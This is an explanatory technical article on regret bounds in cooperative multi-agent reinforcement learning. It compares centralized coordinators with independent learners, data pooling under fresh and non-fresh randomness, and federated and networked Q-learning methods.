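# Centralized and independent learners in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: how information changes regret

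## Regret, and what each learner is allowed to see

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. In the cooperative multi-agent form, several agents work toward one objective. For example, traffic lights in different districts might be controlled together to keep a city's average travel time low. A team can learn through a central coordinator, which sees every agent's observations and chooses every agent's action. It can also consist of independent learners, each of which chooses its own actions from its own observations and receives no messages from the others. Theorists compare the two arrangements by their regret, which is the reward lost during learning compared with always playing the best policy in a stated benchmark class.

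Agents that apply the same rule to the same data arrive at the same estimates, so each can work out what the others will do. When agents have different data, their estimates are private and can differ. If they disagree about the best plan, the team's combined actions may not match any member's plan.

### Bandits and episodic decision processes

The simplest learning problem of this kind is the multi-armed bandit. The learner has $A$ actions, or arms, in an allusion to slot machines. In each round it picks one and receives a random reward from that action's distribution, whose mean it does not know. Suppose there are two actions, which pay 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 and otherwise nothing. Every play of the worse action costs 0.1 on average, and this 0.1 is its gap. Yet the learner has to play it now and then, since it has no other way to find out which action is worse. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi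 (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, write the regret after $T$ rounds as

$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{a_t} = \sum_{a}\Delta_a\,\mathbb{E}[n_a(T)],$$

where $\mu_a$ is the mean reward of action $a$, $\mu^*$ the largest mean, $a_t$ the action of round $t$, $\Delta_a=\mu^*-\mu_a$ the gap, and $n_a(T)$ the number of times the learner plays $a$. Most proofs work with the right-hand side: they bound the number of plays of each bad action, multiply by the gap and add up. Strictly, this quantity is the pseudo-regret. It compares the learner with the action that is best on average, not with the one that happened to pay most. Against the lucky action, random fluctuation alone would in general cost order $\sqrt{T}$.

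An episodic Markov decision process (MDP) adds a state, which the actions can change. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard form, in which each episode has $H$ steps. At step $h$ the learner sees the state $x_h$, picks an action $a_h$, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state whose probability depends on the current state, the action and the step. A policy $\pi$ fixes an action for every state and step, and its value $V^{\pi}_1(x)$ is the average total reward it earns in an episode that starts in $x$.

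Take a robot in a hall with two steps to spend. Waiting pays 0.1 and keeps it in the hall. Going pays nothing but leads to a storeroom with probability 0.8, and any action in the storeroom pays 1. The best policy is to go, and then to wait if the door stayed shut, which is worth $0.8\times 1+0.2\times 0.1=0.82$. Waiting twice is worth 0.2. A learner that judges actions by their immediate reward will wait, and lose 0.62 in every episode. If the learner uses policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, which starts in state $s_k$, its regret over $K$ episodes is

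$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V_1^{*}(s_k)-V_1^{\pi_k}(s_k)\right),$$

with $V_1^*$ the value of the best policy.

Throughout, $K$ is the number of episodes, $H$ the number of steps in each, $T=KH$ the total number of steps, $S$ the number of states and $m$ the number of agents. A bandit is the case $H=S=1$, where $T$ counts rounds. The papers' notation varies. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi write $n$ for rounds and $K$ for arms. *Decentralized Cooperative Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Information Structure* (Kao, Wei and Subramanian, 2021) uses $T$ for steps in its bandit half and for episodes in its MDP half, so formulas that look alike can differ by a power of $H$.

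### Optimism and the single-agent rates

Nearly all the algorithms in this field rest on confidence bounds. After $n$ samples of a reward between 0 and 1, the true mean lies below the sample average plus $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. An optimistic learner computes this upper confidence bound (UCB) for every action and plays the action whose bound is highest. Either the action is as good as hoped, or playing it narrows the bound and so corrects the mistake. Suppose that the bounds hold, with a half-width of $\sqrt{\alpha\ln T/(2n)}$ for some constant $\alpha$. Then an action with gap $\Delta$ can have the highest bound only while its half-width is at least $\Delta/2$, which means for at most about $2\alpha\ln T/\Delta^2$ plays. Each play costs $\Delta$. Summing over the bad actions gives the bound in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey, for $\alpha>2$:

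$$R(T)\le\sum_{a:\Delta_a>0}\left(\frac{2\alpha}{\Delta_a}\ln T+\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-2}\right).$$

In the example with gap 0.1 and $\alpha=3$, this bound is about 832 after a million rounds, while choosing at random would lose 50,000. After ten thousand rounds the bound is 556, which is more than the 500 that choosing at random would lose. Logarithmic bounds like this one are therefore useful only when the number of rounds is large.

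The gap-dependent bound becomes useless as a gap approaches zero, even though choosing an action with a tiny gap adds little regret. All actions with gaps below some $\varepsilon$ together add at most $T\varepsilon$ to the regret, and the others add at most order $A\ln T/\varepsilon$. Choosing $\varepsilon$ to balance the two terms gives a gap-independent bound of order $\sqrt{AT\ln T}$. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) states both bounds for the same algorithm in a single theorem. The gaps appear in the logarithmic bound, but UCB does not need them as input to achieve that rate.

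Neither rate leaves much room. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any learner that does well on every bandit must have regret of at least order $\log T$, with a constant that depends on the reward distributions. In the worst case over gaps the floor is of order $\sqrt{AT}$. The algorithm of *KL-UCB-switch* (2018) attains both limits at once. (When Chang and Lu (2025), in *Multiplayer Information Asymmetric Contextual Bandits*, credit Lai and Robbins with a $\sqrt{T}$ lower bound, they have the wrong one of the two.)

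For episodic MDPs the yardstick comes from Jin and colleagues. They analysed Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates $Q_h(x,a)$ of the reward still to come after action $a$ in state $x$ at step $h$. On the $t$-th visit to an entry, their version updates it by

$$Q_h(x,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,Q_h(x,a)+\alpha_t\left[r_h+V_{h+1}(x')+b_t\right],$$

with learning rate $\alpha_t=(H+1)/(H+t)$ and a bonus $b_t$ of order $\sqrt{H^3/t}$, up to logarithms. The bonus plays the part of the confidence width. All entries start at the highest conceivable value, $H$, and the learner always takes the action with the largest entry. The resulting regret is of order $\sqrt{H^4SAT}$, again up to logarithms. No algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$, so this simple version is a factor $H$ away from the optimum. A bonus that tracks the variance of the estimates saves $\sqrt{H}$ of that. Model-based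 methods, which store estimates of all transition probabilities, had already reached the lower bound, and Kao and colleagues name UCB-Advantage, from 2020, as a model-free method that does so too. Exploration by optimism matters here more than in bandits. Q-learning that merely takes a random action now and then can need a number of episodes exponential in $H$.

The conflicting definitions of $T$ also make two different lower bounds look the same. Kao and colleagues quote a lower bound of $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$ for a learner with $A$ actions in all, which looks identical to Jin's. But their $T$ counts episodes, so with $T=KH$ their bound becomes $\sqrt{HSAT}$, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. Both bounds are correct, because Kao and colleagues assume that transition probabilities are the same at every step, while Jin and colleagues let them change from step to step, which raises the bound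 by that factor.

### Several agents and one reward

Chang, Jafarnia-Jahromi and Jain (2021), in *Online Learning for Cooperative Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits*, carry the bandit over to a team. Each agent has a set of actions of its own. All agents choose at the same moment, and the tuple of their choices, the joint action, determines the distribution of the reward. The number of joint actions, $A_{\text{joint}}$, is the product of the agents' action counts. Take two radios that each choose one of two channels, with these mean rewards:

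| | Radio 2 on channel 1 | Radio 2 on channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Radio 1 on channel 1** | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Radio 1 on channel 2** | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The best joint action is $(1,2)$, with radio 1 on channel 1 and radio 2 on channel 2. The runner-up, $(2,1)$, has a gap of 0.1, so a coordinator that mistakes it for the best loses only 0.1 per round. Independent learners can lose far more from the same mistake. If radio 1 believes that $(1,2)$ is best and radio 2 believes that $(2,1)$ is, both use channel 1, and the mean reward is 0.2, which is 0.7 below the best. The counting argument for UCB does not cover this loss, because it assumes that some learner judged the chosen joint action best, and neither radio judged $(1,1)$ best.

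Xu, Bi and Chang (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Player Q-Learning in Episodic Markov Decision Processes with Information Asymmetry*, define the team version of the episodic MDP. All agents see the current state, and their joint action determines both the reward and the probabilities of the next state. For example, a storeroom door might open only when two robots push it together. A central coordinator then faces an ordinary single-agent problem with $A_{\text{joint}}$ actions, so the bounds of Jin and colleagues apply with $A_{\text{joint}}$ in place of $A$. The upper bound for optimistic Q-learning is of order $\sqrt{H^4SA_{\text{joint}}T}$, and the lower bound is of order $\sqrt{H^2SA_{\text{joint}}T}$. (Xu and colleagues also quote the lower bound once without the $H^2$, but Jin and colleagues prove the form with it.) Ten agents with four actions each have over a million joint actions,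 which makes each bound 512 times as large as for one such agent. A result that independent learners match the coordinator therefore shows that learning separately doesn't worsen the bound, but the bound still grows with the size of the team.

With several agents, the word regret has several meanings. Team regret measures the loss against the best joint policy of all agents:

$$R_{\text{team}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\max_{\boldsymbol\pi}V_1^{\boldsymbol\pi}(s_k)-V_1^{\boldsymbol\pi_k}(s_k)\right),$$

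where $\boldsymbol\pi$ ranges over joint policies. In a team problem all agents receive the same reward, or separate rewards with the same mean, so on average each agent loses exactly what the team loses. This is why Chang and colleagues can speak of regret "per player" and mean team regret. To sum it over the agents would count one loss $m$ times.

Individual regret is one agent's regret, and it needs a benchmark of its own. Where each agent acts in a separate copy of the problem, the benchmark is the best policy in that copy. Where actions interact, a common choice is the best fixed action of agent $i$ given what the others did. In a team bandit this reads

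$$R_i=\max_{b}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\mu(b,a_t^{-i})-\mu(a_t)\right],$$

with $a_t^{-i}$ the other agents' actions in round $t$. It can be zero while team regret grows without limit. Let the two radios settle on $(2,1)$, worth 0.8. Either one, moving alone, would bring the reward down to 0.2, so neither has any individual regret. The team still loses 0.1 in every round, and its regret is linear in $T$. Equilibrium guarantees, which promise only that no agent gains by changing its own behaviour, leave the same room for loss.

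### Data and alignment

*Cooperative Online Learning in Stochastic and Adversarial MDPs* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2022) studies $m$ agents that each act in their own copy of the same MDP. An agent's actions do not affect the others' states or rewards, and the whole team sees all trajectories at the end of each episode. Each agent could eventually find the best policy alone, but a coordinator gives it more data, so it learns faster. Under favourable conditions, pooling data reduces each agent's regret by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$. The paper reports the largest individual regret in the team, which is a stricter measure than the average. Other papers report the sum, which is $m$ times the average, so over $K$ episodes an average of order $\sqrt{K/m}$ and a sum of order $\sqrt{mK}$ describe the same performance.

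When the joint action determines the reward, a coordinator also aligns the agents' choices. Without one, the two radios could each have a million observations and still collide, because they could rank two nearly equal joint actions differently. Ledford and Regli (2026), in *Cost of Structural Learning under Censored Feedback*, describe a harder case. Their tasks give a reward only when enough agents attempt them together, but the agents don't know how many are enough and can't tell an attempt by too few from an unlucky attempt by enough. Agents that explore separately may hardly ever form a large enough group, so their lack of alignment can leave them with no data to learn from. Ledford and Regli's baseline is a coordinator that receives all observations, keeps one set of estimates and selects the joint action, and they prove that its regret is of order $\log T$. Their decentralized agents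 exchange messages, though, so they are not independent learners in the strict sense.

### Why a coordinator is never worse

Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, define the information structure of a team as the statement of who knows what about the system, and when. At time $t$, agent $i$ has information $I_t^i$. This contains at least the agent's own past observations and actions, and at most everybody's:

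$$\{Y^i_{1:t},\,U^i_{1:t-1}\}\subseteq I_t^i\subseteq\{\mathbf{Y}_{1:t},\,\mathbf{U}_{1:t-1}\}.$$

$Y^i$ stands for agent $i$'s observations, $U^i$ for its actions, and bold letters for those of all agents. Every $I_t^i$ equals the set on the right when agents share everything, and the set on the left when they share nothing. Teams that share with a delay or at intervals fall between these two cases.

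A central coordinator has the information in the right-hand set, so the lowest regret it can achieve is at most the lowest that any independent team can achieve against the same benchmark. Given any $m$ learning rules for independent agents, the coordinator can run all of them itself. It gives each rule only the observations that the corresponding agent would have had, draws any random numbers the rule needs, and plays the resulting joint action. The joint actions, states and rewards then have the same probabilities as they would for the independent team, so the regret is the same. The coordinator can also use other strategies, which may lower its regret further.

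The argument assumes that messages to and from the coordinator are free and instantaneous, as Ledford and Regli do for their baseline. It applies to the best possible coordinator, so a poorly designed central algorithm may still do worse than a good decentralized one. Under some information structures, independent learners can replicate the coordinator, which then has no advantage.

By the same reasoning, lower bounds for the coordinator also apply to independent learners. No independent team can beat order $\sqrt{H^2SA_{\text{joint}}T}$ on the worst team MDPs, because no coordinator can. *Regret Lower Bounds for Decentralized Multi-Agent Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2025) proves that every decentralized algorithm in its setting has regret of at least order $\sqrt{K}$, and attributes this to information bottlenecks. With one agent, however, the bound reduces to the known single-agent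 bound, which has the same order in $K$. The rate alone is therefore no evidence that decentralization increases regret. A lower bound for independent learners that grows faster than the regret a coordinator achieves would be such evidence.

### Choosing the benchmark

When all agents see the state, they can carry out the best joint policy separately, with each agent choosing its part based on the state. The same benchmark is therefore fair for both a coordinator and independent learners. It is generally no longer fair when states are private, because independent agents may lack the information they need to carry out that policy.

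Mahajan and Mannan illustrate private information with two devices that share a channel and each observe only their own buffer. In a simplified version, each device has a packet with probability 1/2 in every round, independently of the other device and of the past, and unsent packets vanish. The team earns 1 if exactly one device transmits. A controller that observes both buffers can ensure a success whenever there is at least one packet, which happens in 3/4 of the rounds. Devices that observe only their own buffers transmit with some probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, neither above 1/2, and succeed with probability $p_1+p_2-2p_1p_2$, which never exceeds 1/2. They therefore lose at least 1/4 per round on average compared with the controller, or $T/4$ over $T$ rounds. This loss comes from the missing information and not from learning, because the devices are given every rule and probability of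 the problem in advance.

Linear regret against an all-seeing benchmark can therefore result from planning with limited information rather than from learning. *Multi-agent active perception with prediction rewards* (2020), which deals with planning under a known model, calls the corresponding quantity "loss due to decentralization". *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) derives a per-step loss of this sort for agents that cannot see the full state. That loss is a valid measure of the value of communication, but it does not measure how much reward agents lose while learning.

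For regret to measure only the loss from having to learn, the benchmark must have the same restrictions on information as the learners. *Regret Bounds for Decentralized Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Dynamical Systems* (Asghari, Ouyang and Nayyar, 2020) uses such a benchmark, the best decentralized control when the dynamics are known, and interprets regret against it as "a measure of the cost of not knowing the system dynamics". In the channel example that benchmark earns 1/2 per round, and devices that know the rules have zero regret. A coordinator that sees everything would have regret $-T/4$. Its regret is still no higher than the independent learners', as the simulation argument requires, but the gap now combines the effects of seeing more and learning better.

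Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, show how to compute a benchmark of this restricted kind. They also use the word coordinator, but their coordinator sees less than the central coordinator in the regret comparisons. It sees only the common information, which is what every agent knows and knows that the others know. It gives each agent a prescription, a rule that maps the agent's private observation to an action. For the channel, one best pair of prescriptions is "send whenever you have a packet" for one device and "stay silent" for the other. Choosing prescriptions is equivalent to choosing the agents' strategies directly, but easier. In a small example with binary variables, the search shrinks from 256 strategy pairs to 32 pairs of prescriptions.

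### The information structures

Independent learners are not allowed to communicate while they learn, but many papers let them agree beforehand on a protocol, which can include rules, orderings of the joint actions, or random seeds that serve as shared randomness. The protocol and the agents' observations determine whether they can hold shared estimates, computed from common information by the same rule. *Optimal Cooperative Multiplayer Learning Bandits with Noisy Rewards and No Communication* (Chang and Lu, 2023) studies an intermediate case, in which agents see one another's actions but receive separate random rewards. They therefore agree on how often the team has tried each joint action but observe different average rewards for it.

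Papers label these cases with letters inconsistently, so the table uses descriptive names. In 2021, Chang and colleagues called private rewards with hidden actions Problem B, and private rewards with visible actions B′. In Chang and Lu's 2025 paper and in that of Xu and colleagues, B is the case with visible actions and C is the case with hidden actions. The column for states does not apply to bandits.

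| Information structure | States | Other agents' actions | Rewards | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central coordinator | Sees all | Sees and chooses all | Sees all | A single set |
| Pooled data, separate copies | Each agent sees its own; the team sees all after each episode | The team sees all after each episode | The team sees all after each episode | Shared |
| Common rewards, hidden actions | All agents see the same state | Hidden | All agents receive the same reward | Shared, given an agreed protocol |
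| Private rewards, visible actions | All agents see the same state | Visible after each step | Each agent sees its own, with the same mean | Private averages, shared counts |
| Private rewards, hidden actions | All agents see the same state | Hidden | Each agent sees its own, with the same mean | Private |
| One-way observation | Both agents see the same state | The follower sees the leader's action before choosing; the leader never sees the follower's | Both agents receive the same reward | Private |
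| Private states | Each agent sees its own; a one-way link may reveal one agent's state to the other | Hidden | The agents know the cost function but do not observe the costs | Private |
| No agreed protocol | Varies | Varies | Varies | Even agents with equal data cannot predict one another's choices |

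## Pooling data when agents do not affect each other

Suppose sixteen cleaning robots work in sixteen identical buildings, each in its own copy of the same episodic MDP. They have no joint action to agree on, so they don't harm each other when their estimates differ, and a central coordinator's only advantage is that it can pool their data. Each robot's individual regret is measured against the best policy in its own copy.

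### The gain from pooling

An estimate based on $n$ samples is typically off by about $c/\sqrt n$, for some constant $c$, and the loss per episode of an optimistic learner shrinks at the same rate. After $k$ episodes an independent learner has data from $k$ episodes, while a team of $m$ agents that pools everything has data from $mk$. Each agent's regret over $K$ episodes is therefore about

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{c}{\sqrt{k}}\approx 2c\sqrt{K}\ \text{ alone,}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{c}{\sqrt{mk}}\approx 2c\sqrt{K/m}\ \text{ with pooled data.}$$

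With 16 agents and 10,000 episodes, pooling data reduces each agent's regret from $200c$ to $50c$ and the team's total regret from $3{,}200c$ to $800c$. Both fall by a factor of $\sqrt{16}=4$.

Many papers call this a linear speedup because they count episodes per agent. To bring the average loss per episode below $\varepsilon$, an agent on its own needs about $4c^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, and each agent in a pooled team of 16 needs a sixteenth of that. Pooling therefore saves time, but the team still plays the same number of episodes in total as the single agent.

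Lower bounds confirm that independent learners do worse here. An agent that receives no messages is learning alone, so its worst-case regret is at least of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$. (This is the bound $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$ from the previous section with $T=KH$.) Teams that pool their data stay below that by a factor of $\sqrt m$, and the loss from learning separately is at most this factor.

Pooling helps more when the gaps are fixed and the number of rounds is large. In a bandit with gap $\Delta$, ruling out the worse action takes about $\ln T/\Delta^2$ plays of it, no matter which agents make them. Sixteen independent learners must each make that many plays, while a pooled team needs only that many in total, so the team's total regret is lower by a factor of almost 16.

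### Fresh randomness

The estimate above assumed that $m$ agents produce $m$ independent samples. Lancewicki and colleagues call this fresh randomness. If two agents take the same action in the same state at the same step, their next states and costs are separate random draws. (They count costs where other papers count rewards, so an optimistic estimate is one that is too low.)

Under fresh randomness the agents can simply all do the same thing. After each episode, the algorithm coop-ULCVI estimates the transition probabilities and costs from all trajectories and computes an optimistic estimate of the cost of each action. Every agent then plays the action with the lowest estimate. The estimates are shared, so all agents have the same policy, and even agents that meet in the same state add independent samples. With high probability the largest individual regret in the team is of order

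$$\sqrt{\frac{H^3SAK}{m}},$$

up to logarithms and lower-order terms.

No algorithm can do better, because a single agent with $mK$ episodes could imitate the team. It would play all $m$ agents' first episodes in turn, update, then play their second episodes, and so on. The team's total regret is therefore at least that of the best single agent with $mK$ episodes, which is of order $\sqrt{H^3SA\cdot mK}$. Dividing by $m$ gives a lower bound on the average individual regret that matches the upper bound.

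This reduction works in only one direction. A single agent can learn from each episode before it starts the next, while the team plays $m$ episodes at once with the same knowledge. In the first episode no agent knows anything, so all $m$ may do badly. Upper bounds for pooled teams therefore contain a start-up term that does not shrink as the team grows. This term doesn't depend on $\sqrt K$, so it disappears from the leading order, but it can be large in practice.

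### Non-fresh randomness

Drones flying together meet the same wind, and cars on the same road at the same time meet the same traffic. Lancewicki and colleagues model such cases with non-fresh randomness. Before each episode, the environment draws one outcome for each combination of state, action and step, and every agent that takes that action in that state at that step gets that outcome.

In this setting, agents that start in the same state and follow the same deterministic policy go through the same states, take the same actions and see the same costs. Sixteen agents then collect sixteen copies of one trajectory. Pooling them adds no information, so individual regret is again of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$. The proof for fresh randomness fails here because it assumes that the agents' samples are independent. Optimistic algorithms have this problem by design because they compute one deterministic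 policy from the shared estimates.

Agents that spread out can do better, but only up to a point. Lancewicki and colleagues prove that on some MDP every algorithm has average individual regret of at least order

$$H\sqrt{SK}+\sqrt{\frac{H^3SAK}{m}}.$$

The term $H\sqrt{SK}$ remains however many agents there are. With fresh randomness and a very large team, regret would grow only logarithmically with $K$.

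The construction behind $H\sqrt{SK}$ keeps all agents in the same state. They start in a state $s_0$, where action $a_1$ leads to one of $S$ bandit states with equal probability. Every other action leads to a bad state, where each remaining step has the maximal cost of 1. In each bandit state, one hidden action is slightly more likely than the others to have zero cost, and afterwards the agents return to $s_0$. Agents learn nothing in the bad state, so they all choose $a_1$. Its outcome is the same for every agent, so they all reach the same bandit state. There they can divide the $A$ actions among themselves, but they can't explore the other $S-1$ bandit states at the same time.

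A bandit problem that the team visits $X$ times costs each agent about $\sqrt{(1+A/m)X}$. With enough agents the $A/m$ vanishes, because the team sees the outcome of every action on every visit. The 1 stays, since each action still yields only one random outcome per visit. Each bandit state gets about $K/S$ visits at a given step. Summing over $S$ states and order $H$ steps gives

$$SH\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{A}{m}\right)\frac{K}{S}}\approx H\sqrt{SK}+H\sqrt{\frac{SAK}{m}}.$$

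A second construction, where the agents must also find the right step to act, raises the term containing $m$ by another factor of $\sqrt H$. The two terms of the full bound are equal at $m=HA$, so with 10 steps and 4 actions, the bound hardly falls once the team has more than about 40 agents.

### Making the agents scatter

The simplest way to separate the agents is to let each take random actions with probability $\varepsilon$. But a single bad action can lose reward of order $H$ in an episode, so $\varepsilon$ has to be tiny. It then takes at least about $\sqrt{K/(SA)}$ agents to gain anything, and this number grows with the number of episodes. In bandits, agents can instead drop actions that are clearly bad and choose at random among the rest. In an MDP, an agent that does this at every step strays too far from the good policy and may rarely reach the states that matter.

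The algorithm coop-ULCAE combines the two ideas. For each action it computes an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the cost, and it eliminates any action whose optimistic estimate is worse than the pessimistic estimate of another action. In each episode an agent follows the optimistic policy with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Otherwise it picks one step at random, takes a random remaining action there, and follows the optimistic policy at all other steps.

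Up to the step of its deviation, the agent reaches each state with the same probability as under the optimistic policy, so the team tests alternatives in the states that this policy visits. The deviation is also cheap, because elimination has already removed the clearly bad actions. This allows a much larger $\varepsilon$. Leaving out factors of $H$, the regret from following the optimistic policy is about $\sqrt{SAK/(m\varepsilon)}$, and exploration adds about $\sqrt{SAK\varepsilon}$. For teams of up to $A^2$ agents, $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt m$ balances the two. With all factors included, the regret is of order

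$$\sqrt{H^5SK}+\sqrt{\frac{H^7SAK}{\sqrt m}}.$$

The term that depends on the number of agents $m$ shrinks only with the fourth root of $m$, so 16 agents halve it, whereas with fresh randomness they would divide it by four. The first term dominates once $m>H^4A^2$, and the bound is then within a factor of $H^{3/2}$ of the lower bound. With 10 steps and 4 actions, that takes 160,000 agents, while the lower bound levels off at about 40 agents. Lancewicki and colleagues leave the true dependence on $m$ open.

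The agents hold shared estimates under both kinds of randomness. They can all make the same choices when the randomness is fresh, but when it is non-fresh they need private random draws or an agreed division of labour to avoid duplicating one another's observations.

### Costs chosen by an adversary

Costs may also change from episode to episode without following a probability distribution. In the adversarial model, an opponent fixes the costs of all episodes before learning starts. The benchmark is then the best fixed policy in hindsight.

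The algorithms for this case estimate the cost of every action in every state, including those that no agent tried. They divide each observed cost by the probability of observing it, and use zero where there is no observation, so that the estimate is right on average. A small added constant keeps the estimate from becoming too large. If each agent visits a given state and action with probability $q$, then under fresh randomness the probability that at least one of $m$ agents visits them is $1-(1-q)^m$. For $q=0.05$, this rises from 0.05 with one agent to 0.56 with 16. Observed costs are then multiplied by about 1.8 instead of 20, which makes the estimates far less noisy.

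With non-fresh randomness this formula no longer holds, because the agents' paths are correlated. If the transition probabilities are known, the algorithm can estimate the probability by simulating the team many times. If they are unknown, the agents use an agreed protocol that assigns one agent to each combination of episode, step $h$ and action $a$. That agent follows the common policy up to step $h$ and then takes action $a$. There are $HAK$ such tasks, and a team of at least $\sqrt K$ agents can divide them so that no agent explores in more than $HA\sqrt K$ episodes.

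Lancewicki and colleagues give the following bounds on the largest individual regret, without logarithms and lower-order terms:

| Randomness | Costs | Transitions | Regret achieved | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Random | Unknown | $\sqrt{H^3SAK/m}$ | $\sqrt{H^3SAK/m}$ |
| Fresh | Adversarial | Known | $H\sqrt K+\sqrt{H^2SAK/m}$ | $H\sqrt K+\sqrt{H^2SAK/m}$ |
| Fresh | Adversarial | Unknown | $H\sqrt K+\sqrt{H^4S^2AK/m}$ | $H\sqrt K+\sqrt{H^3SAK/m}$ |
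| Non-fresh | Random | Unknown | $\sqrt{H^5SK}+\sqrt{H^7SAK/\sqrt m}$ | $H\sqrt{SK}+\sqrt{H^3SAK/m}$ |
| Non-fresh | Adversarial | Known | $H\sqrt{SK}+\sqrt{H^2SAK/m}$ | $H\sqrt{SK}+\sqrt{H^2SAK/m}$ |
| Non-fresh | Adversarial | Unknown | $H^2S\sqrt K$, if $m\ge\sqrt K$ | $H\sqrt{SK}+\sqrt{H^3SAK/m}$ |

With adversarial costs, the regret bound has a term that does not depend on $m$, even under fresh randomness. A team large enough to observe every cost in every episode would still not know the next episode's costs, and a single learner with that much information has regret of at least order $H\sqrt K$. When transitions are unknown and randomness is fresh, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt{HS}$ in the term that depends on $m$, a gap that is also open for single agents.

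### Messages over a network

In the settings so far, every agent sees every trajectory at the end of each episode. *Provably Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Fully Decentralized Communication* (Lidard, Madhushani and Leonard, 2021) removes the central server and lets agents communicate only with their neighbours in a network. At each step, an agent sends its state, action, reward and next state to its neighbours, who forward the message until it has travelled $\gamma$ links. Each agent runs optimistic Q-learning on the data that reaches it.

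Different agents receive different messages, so their estimates are private and can disagree. This costs them data but causes no conflict, as each acts in its own copy. Agents within $\gamma$ links of one another all receive each other's samples, so a group in which every pair is that close behaves like a small pooled team. Let $g$ be the smallest number of such groups that covers the network. A group of size $n_j$ has total regret proportional to $\sqrt{n_j}$, and the sum of these roots over $g$ groups is at most $\sqrt{gm}$. The leading part of the team's total regret is therefore of order

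$$\sqrt{g\,m\,H^4SAT}.$$

Lidard and colleagues state their theorem without the factor $g$, but it appears in the last line of their proof. The factor matters because without any links $g=m$, and the bound becomes $m\sqrt{H^4SAT}$, the regret of $m$ isolated learners. If 16 agents are in a line and messages travel three links, four groups of four neighbours cover the line. Then $g=4$, and the bound on total regret is $\sqrt{4\times16}=8$ times the single-agent bound, compared with 16 times for isolated agents and 4 times for a fully pooled team. Longer message paths would lower the bound, but the analysis assumes that no message travels more than $H$ links, so with $H=10$ steps per episode the line still needs two groups.

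Even with $g=1$, the bound is larger than that of Lancewicki and colleagues by a factor of $H$, because it relies on the simplest version of Q-learning. The agents also send messages at every step, so communication grows in proportion to $T$.

### A fixed number of communication rounds

Agents can communicate far less often if they wait until they have something new to report. *Provably Efficient Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dubey and Pentland, 2021) studies MDPs with too many states for a table. A known list of $d$ features describes each state and action, and rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features. In such a linear MDP, a learner estimates $d$ weights per step by regression, and the bounds depend on $d$ instead of the numbers of states and actions.

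Between synchronisations, each CoopLSVI agent keeps learning from its own data and maintains a matrix that records which directions in feature space its data cover. The determinant of this matrix grows a lot when new data cover a poorly explored direction, and hardly at all when they cover directions that are already well explored. An agent requests a synchronisation when the logarithm of this growth exceeds a threshold $B$ divided by the number of episodes since the last synchronisation. All agents then exchange their new data through a server.

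Dubey and Pentland prove that at most $2H\sqrt{d(K/B)\log(mK)}+4H$ episodes include communication. The choice $B=K\log(mK)/(dm^2)$ turns this into

$$2dHm+4H,$$

which does not depend on the number of episodes. (Their own text gives the looser $dHm^3$ for the same threshold.) With 16 agents, 10 features and 10 steps this makes at most 3,240 rounds, whether the agents play a hundred thousand episodes or a billion. Total regret stays at order $\sqrt{md^3H^4K}$ up to logarithms, as for a single learner with $mK$ episodes.

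The number of synchronisation rounds is constant, but the amount of data sent grows with the length of the run, because at each synchronisation the agents send every transition collected since the last one.

### Summaries instead of trajectories

Federated learning avoids this by keeping the raw data with the agents. For example, hospitals that learn a treatment policy together may not be allowed to share patient records, but they could send summary statistics to a server. The server combines these and sends back a policy, which all agents follow until the next round.

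*Federated Q-Learning* (2023) does this for MDPs with finitely many states and actions. Its agents follow the common policy until one agent's visits to some combination of state, action and step reach roughly $1/(mH^2)$ of the team's earlier total for that combination. All agents then stop and report. Each round therefore increases at least one visit count by at least that fraction. A count can grow by a factor of $1+1/(mH^2)$ only about $mH^2\log T$ times before it reaches $T$. There are $HSA$ counts, so the number of rounds is at most of order $mH^3SA\log T$.

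Later algorithms reduced the regret, the number of rounds, or both. *Federated Q-Learning with Reference-Advantage Decomposition* (2024) introduced FedQ-Advantage, which splits each value estimate into a reference value and a small correction. Once the reference is accurate enough, the algorithm stops updating it, which makes the estimates less noisy. *Federated UCBVI* (Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced Fed-UCBVI, a model-based algorithm in which each agent estimates its transition probabilities and uses them to compute values, and the server averages those values.

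Fed-UCBVI needs fewer rounds because it has a better stopping rule. Ideally, the agents would synchronise whenever the team's total count for some state, action and step has doubled, which can happen only about $\log T$ times per count. But no agent knows the total between rounds, so early on each agent watches for a doubling of its own count. Once the counts are large enough, each agent multiplies its number of new visits by $m$ to estimate the team's. This works because all agents follow the same policy in the same kind of environment, so each agent's visits are a representative sample of the team's.

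Fed-UCBVI's values must also be consistent across agents. The value of an action at step $h$ depends on the values at step $h+1$, which the server cannot recompute because it does not have the raw data. Each round therefore works backwards through the episode. The server updates the values for step $H$ and sends them to the agents, which use them to prepare their statistics for step $H-1$. This continues back to the first step, so one round takes $H$ exchanges.

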